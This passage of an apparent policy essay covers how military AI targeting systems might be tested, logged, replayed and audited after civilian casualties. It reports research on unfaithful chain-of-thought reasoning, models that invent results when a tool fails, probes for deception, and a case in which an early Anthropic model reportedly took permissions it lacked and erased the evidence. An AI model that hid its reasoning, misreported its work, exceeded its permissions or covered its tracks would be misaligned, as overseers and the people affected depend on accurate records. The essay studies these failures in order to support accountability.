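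Six countries could each take up to three actions per turn for 14 turns, or 252 in total, so even Llama's civilian strikes were only about 1.4% of the maximum. But the list of actions labelled these targets as civilian, so the models did not choose them by mistake. Drinkall notes that the design may have encouraged aggression, because half of the available actions were strikes. The models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The simulation also did not test whether a model would notice that a supposed military building was a school, which was the ability that mattered most at Minab.

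In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models know the rules. They used AI models to turn American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics into 519 multiple-choice questions, checked the questions by hand, and gave them to 21 models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, with 95.4%. One question describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions.

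A model can therefore get full marks by repeating the rule, without deciding whether 15 deaths are excessive. GPT-4o tied for first place in this test, yet it struck civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. Knowing the rule and following it are evidently different abilities, so a standard for an AI system should require evidence of both.

Johns and colleagues also count every refusal to answer as a failure. That is sensible for questions about what a regulation says, but a targeting system sometimes has to refuse. Its test should therefore include both lawful and unlawful requests, and penalise the system for getting either kind wrong.

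In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models in January and February 2026. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and had the models recommend a course of action. The compliance score measures how often a model's recommendation respected a legal constraint when one applied.

| Model | Compliance score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
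| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
| Three large open models | 75.6% to 82.2% |
| Three small models run on a laptop | 31.0% to 38.5% |

Even the best model broke a constraint about once in every twelve opportunities. Across all the models, disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27%. Models that mentioned more of the relevant constraints also complied more often, so Li and colleagues think most violations came from failing to notice a constraint. This suggests also requiring the system to list the legal constraints it has found before it recommends anything. A reviewer could then check whether the list left out a nearby hospital, for example.

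Refusals were a poor guide to safety. The models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the comparably violent scenarios set in the post-Soviet region. The refusals apparently depended on the topic rather than on whether the attack was lawful.

Li and colleagues also compressed the small models to save memory, and the smallest model's score fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. An army that tests an uncompressed model and then installs a compressed version on a vehicle can't rely on the original result.

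Three experts in military law wrote the grading checklists, but GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 applied them and decided by majority vote. All three models were also being graded, as was Gemini, which was not used as a grader. This weakness could hardly explain the huge gap between large and small models, but it makes GPT's 3.5-point lead over Gemini less trustworthy.

Li and colleagues also deleted between 20% and 80% of the sentences in each scenario, or replaced facts with conflicting reports. They report that decisions became much worse as they removed more information. A reasonable commander would often ask for more information before deciding. But the study's score for decision quality covers target choice, resource use, timing and protection of one's own forces, and doesn't separately measure whether a model asks for more information. Companies have since replaced the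 leading models in this test, and no comparable published test seems to cover the models of late 2026.

### Testing the people and the software together

In *Testing the Limits* (August 2026), Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey argue that states should test a model together with its data, its screens, the people who use it, the chain of command and the pace of operations, not just by itself. Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey teaches international law at Utrecht. Under their proposal, states would have to prove before deployment that the whole arrangement can operate within the law, and companies would have to give states the information needed to do so. Independent reviewers would examine both the system's technical performance and how people work with it.

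Shoker and Dorsey write that AI companies currently set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support. They also criticise a Pentagon report about an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. The time saved is not evidence that the faster check finds as many schools as the slower one.

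One objection is that requiring proof could keep out a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it would assist. The proposal also doesn't say how much proof would be enough. The army could address both problems by giving two similar teams the same old target records, with known errors planted among them, and letting only one team use the tool. If that team approves fewer civilian sites in the same time, without rejecting many more genuine targets, there is a good case for using the tool. A tool that scores well on its own would still fail this test if it made its users careless.

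Such a test needs many planted errors. If a team catches 18 out of 20, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is above 90% would take at least 29 planted errors, and with only 29 the team would have to catch them all. The errors also have to resemble real ones, and the team must not know how many there are, because people search harder when they know there is something to find.

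The result holds only for conditions like those in the test, so the rules for using the system should include those conditions. If the teams had ten minutes for each target in the test, a commander who knows this and cuts the time to one minute is relying on a check that nobody has shown to work at that speed.

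## Recording and auditing what an AI system had to go on

A test before deployment shows how often a team and its software make mistakes under test conditions, but investigators of a real strike need to know which records the system found, what it put on the screen and what the officer did next. In Galić's trial, UN officers' reports documented protests that his staff had never written down. Outsiders are unlikely to have notes of what a program displayed inside a headquarters, so there may be no record unless the system keeps one.

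### Counterparts to the tribunals' evidence

Most of the evidence that tribunals use has a rough counterpart in software.

| Evidence about a commander | Counterpart for an AI system | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | Logs of every document, image and message the model received | An item may have had no effect on the output |
| Orders | System settings, such as standing instructions, score thresholds and the list of databases to search | The person who chose a setting may not have foreseen its effect |
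| Protests | Error reports, rejected recommendations and damage assessments | They inform the people who read them, and usually not the model |
| Testimony | The model's stated reasoning | Nobody can assume that it describes the real grounds |
| Patterns of where shells landed | Statistics on how often the recommendations were right | Someone has to establish what each target really was |

Of the evidence used to show what a commander knew, protests are the hardest to apply to AI systems. Galić himself learned something when a UN officer complained to him, but a user's error report normally leaves a model unchanged until someone retrains it, changes its instructions or corrects its data. The report is therefore evidence about whoever received it and failed to act.

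Settings can matter as much as orders do. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a language model invented a file name when it called another program. The researchers traced this to a standing instruction to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model reported that the file was missing. An army could suppress a warning in the same way by telling its system to return only coordinates, and only a log of the settings would reveal the instruction.

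### Replaying one decision

To replay a decision, investigators load the same software with the same inputs and check whether it makes the same recommendation. For that they need:

- the exact version of the model, including any compression, and the settings that control randomness;
- the full prompt, including standing instructions that the officer never sees;
- copies of everything the system retrieved, with the date of each item and the time of retrieval;
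- the databases it searched, and the searches that found nothing;
- the outputs, including raw scores, any written reasoning and the screen as the officer saw it;
- the officer's name, the pages they opened, the time they spent on each and their decision.

The copies matter because a link to a target record leads to whatever the record contains today, which may include a correction that someone made after the strike. The list of searches matters because it shows what the system could not have found. At Minab, such a list would have shown that nothing searched the tool in which the analyst had recorded the changes.

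Suppose a system recommends striking a warehouse, and investigators later find that it never retrieved a report about a clinic there. They run the system on the original file 30 times, because the same input can produce different outputs, and it recommends the strike 28 times. Then they add the report and run it another 30 times. If the system now recommends the strike only twice, the failure to retrieve the report changed the recommendation, and the investigators should look at whoever decided which databases to connect. If it still recommends the strike 27 times, a better search would not have helped, and the problem is how the model handles contrary evidence.

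Karvonen and colleagues used this method on ordinary conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 runs. A typical investigation involved 5 to 15 such edits and cost one or two dollars. Replaying a military system would cost more, but probably not enough to justify skipping it after a strike that killed civilians.

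Storage isn't a serious obstacle either, at least for text and still images. If each target file were 100 megabytes, the files for the 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign would take up 1.3 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Hours of drone video for each target would need far more space. The army would also have to archive every version of the model it used. If a company ran the model on its own computers, the contract would have to require the company to keep retired versions.

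Investigators can't rerun an officer's decision to test what information the officer used. If the log shows that a two-page report was open for only five seconds, they can prove that the officer didn't read it. But if it was open for five minutes, they can't prove from the log that the officer was paying attention.

### What the stated reasoning is worth

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a targeting system, this could look like testimony that a building is military because it has a guard post and no civilian traffic. To test whether such accounts omit something important, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards one of the options. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

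Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek did so 39% of the time. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

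Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models. Each answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, or about 29% of those given with a hint. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. A model's maker and training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

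The kind of hint also mattered. When the hint appealed to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the reasoning acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. An officer could easily give such a hint by accident, for example by asking the system to "confirm the barracks at these coordinates." That wording suggests the answer, and the system may then list a guard post and a wall as its reasons without mentioning the request.

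Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning that the model writes before answering and in the answer it gives the user, and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers. A log that keeps only the explanation on the officer's screen would therefore omit most of these acknowledgements. The exact percentages are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

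Even accurate reasons may come after the decision. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought:

- A second AI model read the text so far.
- The researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once.
- A probe, which is a small classifier, read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works.

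On relatively easy questions that mostly required recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer long before it was evident from the text. On hard science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and internal state changed almost together. The researchers measured a mismatch between the two of 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. The contrast was smaller for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, where the figures were 0.435 and 0.227.

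Settling on an answer early isn't a fault. An experienced officer may recognise a tank at once and write down the reasons later. But reasons written down later are weak evidence of what someone weighed at the time, and checking a familiar type of target may resemble the easy questions more than the hard ones.

False reasons can also mislead an investigation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a static sign. The car's written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead", so engineers look for a failure in detection when the failure was in classification. After a strike on a school, a similar false explanation could lead investigators to blame the satellite image when the system had misread a good one.

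A system's stated reasoning is still worth keeping. If it includes "the file lists this as a school, but the officer wants a strike package", investigators have important evidence even if the reasoning is incomplete. An omission proves much less, because the input may have contained the word "school" even if the chain of thought never mentions one. Investigators can check that directly in the input log.

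### Reading a model's activations

If the stated reasoning is unreliable, investigators might try to read the model's activations instead. No one would need to have stored these, because investigators could recompute them from the archived model and the logged input.

Several results suggest that models contain more information than they express. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared the factual knowledge researchers could extract from three models' internal states with the knowledge revealed in their outputs. The internal measure was higher in all 12 comparisons, but the average gap ranged from 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Gemma.

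Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a more extreme case. They asked a very small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and each of the others contained one change that made it invalid. The model answered yes every time, but a probe of its activations separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with a score of 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

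Villuri and colleagues found that most of the information was also in the raw scores the model gave to "yes" and "no", so the model was not necessarily hiding answers it knew. Those scores separated the conclusions at 0.89 without any probe, but the score for "yes" was always higher. Correcting this with a single number raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a targeting system, this would look like a badly set threshold, and a person might be responsible for it. An investigator could find it from logged scores, which are much easier to obtain than access to the model's internals.

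The probe scored only 0.58 on a task that the model could not do, tracking an ant along a long path. This is reassuring, because a method that found hidden knowledge in every case would be useless as evidence.

A probe can also measure the wrong thing. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained a model on a game in which it had to report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The model learned to lie to the rival every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 at detecting the true bit in conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

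With allies, the true bit and the answer the game called for were always the same, so the first probe could have learned to detect either. With rivals they were opposites, and the probe's score of almost zero means it got nearly everything backwards. Someone who saw only that result might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth. Jayabahu cautions that the second probe may only have found a copy of the input, since the prompt stated the secret bit, and that it had about twice as many training examples.

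The same mistake would be easy to make with target records. Suppose engineers train a probe to detect schools, using only records whose labels are correct. Because the label always matches the building in that data, the probe might learn to detect the label instead. It would then miss the school in the Minab file, which was wrongly labelled a barracks. To prevent this, the engineers would need to include records with known labelling errors in the training data.

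Probes designed to detect lying have had mixed results. Jayabahu cites a 2025 study in which probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on strategic deception they had not seen in training, and later studies in which they scored below chance. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detection methods often fail when researchers apply them to a different type of lie, and that some probes confuse lies with sentences containing "not". A system that mislabels a school because of an old record isn't lying, so these probes would have no lie to detect.

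A newer method turns activations into readable text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained one model to describe a target model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. They tested the method on clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where the target model invented a result without disclosing it. Some of the descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the target model represented the result as fake. A targeting assistant that couldn't reach the no-strike list and reported "no conflicts found" would be a similar case.

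These descriptions often contain false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced them with a short final phase of training that rewarded accurate statements, but extending this phase made the descriptions vague. Scores on the test for invented results also varied widely between training runs. Their improvements did not make the method better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which is close to what a court would most want to know.

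Karvonen and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale. They gave AI agents the transcript of a conversation and asked them to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading activations, including the method that Bazzani and Mossing studied. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the feature to be edited and the behaviour, but almost never how one affected the other.

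An investigator can separate three things that people might mean by saying that a model "knew" about a school. An input log can show that a note about the school reached the model. A probe can suggest that the model represented the note's contents. Only a rerun without the note can show whether it affected the recommendation. None of this gives the model a mental element in the legal sense, but it can show which human choice to examine. This is probably the choice of databases if the note never reached the model, or the choice of model or settings if it did but had no effect.

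### Auditing a sample of decisions

A replay explains one decision, but auditors can estimate how often a system is wrong by checking a random sample. Suppose they draw 300 recommendations, investigate each one thoroughly and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of all 300 being correct would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. To show the same for a rate of 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 cases without a mistake.

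If the auditors find one mistake, they need 473 cases in total to support the same claim about 1%, and if they find two, they need 628. They must choose the sample size in advance, because auditors who keep drawing cases until the results look good will eventually pass some bad systems.

A sample with no errors can still miss a serious problem with one type of building. If 2% of the recommendations concern sites that were once schools, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if all six are correct, the error rate for former schools could be as high as 39%, since 0.61⁶ is about 5%. Auditors worried about schools have to draw a separate sample of 300 former schools, or check all of them if there are fewer.

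The hardest part is establishing the truth about each case. Auditors may have recent images, maps and local witnesses for a building, but nothing except the data the system used for a person it identified as a fighter. They cannot treat unresolved cases as correct. If 20 of the 300 cases remained unresolved and all 20 were wrong, those alone would make the error rate in the sample 6.7%.

As with a test before deployment, the result holds only for the version and conditions that the auditors sampled. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the performance of military AI can also degrade after deployment, so auditors would need to draw new samples regularly.

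A commander who reads in an audit that 5% of the recommendations are wrong can no longer claim to have assumed they were all sound. This gives commanders a reason not to ask for audits, so someone else should decide whether to hold one.

### Who could require the records

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. Reviewers could refuse to approve a system that keeps no usable logs, but the Article doesn't require them to, and it doesn't require states to publish their reviews. A state could also argue that software that only recommends targets is neither a weapon nor a method of warfare.

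The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision-support systems. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it should. Their proposal would require a legal review of these systems, a named person accountable for each engagement, and logs and readable reasoning traces that the military must preserve. They would also write these requirements into purchasing rules, so that companies would have to supply "faithful" reasoning traces and declare what they cannot explain.

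Purchasing rules are probably the quickest way to set requirements, since the Pentagon can write them without a treaty. But the experiments on hints suggest that nobody can yet guarantee faithful reasoning, and a company could appear to meet a requirement for it by supplying fluent text. Requiring complete input logs is more realistic because an inspector can check whether anything is missing.

The US-backed political declaration on military AI, quoted in West (2024), *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, says that states should develop military AI with methods, data sources and documentation that are "auditable by their relevant defense personnel". The declaration isn't binding, and this measure covers how a state builds a system but not the record of each decision. It also leaves the auditing to the defence establishment. West thinks that the existing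 rules on command and state responsibility are sufficient, and that commanders mainly need predictable systems, training and discipline. But it would be difficult to apply those rules to a particular strike without records of individual decisions.

UN General Assembly resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. In its briefing for the meeting, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch called for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have adequate safeguards. It also wanted states to require traceability in every system and to develop common practices for auditing and post-attack reviews. The exchanges cannot impose these measures, but they may influence what states later agree to.

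The EU AI Act comes closest to a binding duty to keep logs. Under Articles 12, 19 and 26, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. For systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage, the logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. An investigator would want almost the same information about a military target.

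But Article 2 excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Still, if companies can build such logs into a face-matching system for the police, they can hardly claim that doing so for an army is technically impossible. Keeping logs for only six months would be too short for a war, however, since the judgment against Galić came more than nine years after he left his post.

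International judges have limited power to obtain the records. Under Article 72 of the Rome Statute, a state can object that disclosure would harm its national security. The court and the state then look for a compromise, such as a summary, a redacted version or a closed hearing. If the state still refuses, the judges may draw an inference about the missing fact. They would have to be careful about drawing one against an officer on trial, who may have no control over what the government withholds.

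### Secrecy, tampering and access

Human Rights Watch distinguishes several reasons why people can't see how a system reached its output, and each needs a different remedy. If nobody documented the process, a logging duty would help. If the information is classified or a trade secret, an auditor needs clearance and a legal right to see it. If the model's computation is hard to interpret, even full access may not be enough. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that the basis of these models' decisions may not be "interpretable or auditable with high confidence".

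Some secrecy is justified, because a target log could reveal an informant, the resolution of a satellite or how to fool the software. These risks justify restricting who reads a log, but they don't justify failing to keep one.

An army might also alter its logs after a disaster. A common protection uses a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a different string. If every log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, nobody can change an old entry without recalculating the hashes in all the later ones. The army could then send the latest hash each day to a parliamentary auditor, who would learn nothing about the targets but could later detect whether someone had rewritten the log. The method doesn't detect an entry that was false from the start, or an event the system never recorded.

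The software itself may be able to tamper with the evidence. Bazzani and Mossing report that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a way to gain permissions it didn't have and then removed evidence of what it had done. When Anthropic's researchers converted the model's activations into text, the text described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. A targeting agent should therefore send its log to a separate system that it cannot edit.

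The log should also identify a legally responsible person. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can establish only that an AI agent exists and had permission to act. An entry reading "agent 14 approved by system administrator" would meet the software's requirements but be of little help to a prosecutor.

AI companies began to address a similar access problem in late 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore gave "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and will publish its own risk assessments. OpenAI agreed to narrower arrangements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI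 for four months and may publicly explain the limits of their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed these agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

The arrangement suits military records in one respect, because it lets outsiders see confidential material and publish their conclusions without publishing the material. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets conditions that would also make sense for an army's auditors. It calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.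 GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that assessments should be continuous, with detailed reports at least quarterly and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns.

But these companies invited their evaluators in and agreed with them on what the evaluators could see. An army under investigation for a strike has more reason to refuse access, or to hand over everything except the most relevant file. Its auditors would need a legal right of entry that the army cannot withdraw and the power to choose which cases they examine. The army would also need to be under a duty to keep the records before anyone knows which strike will be disputed.
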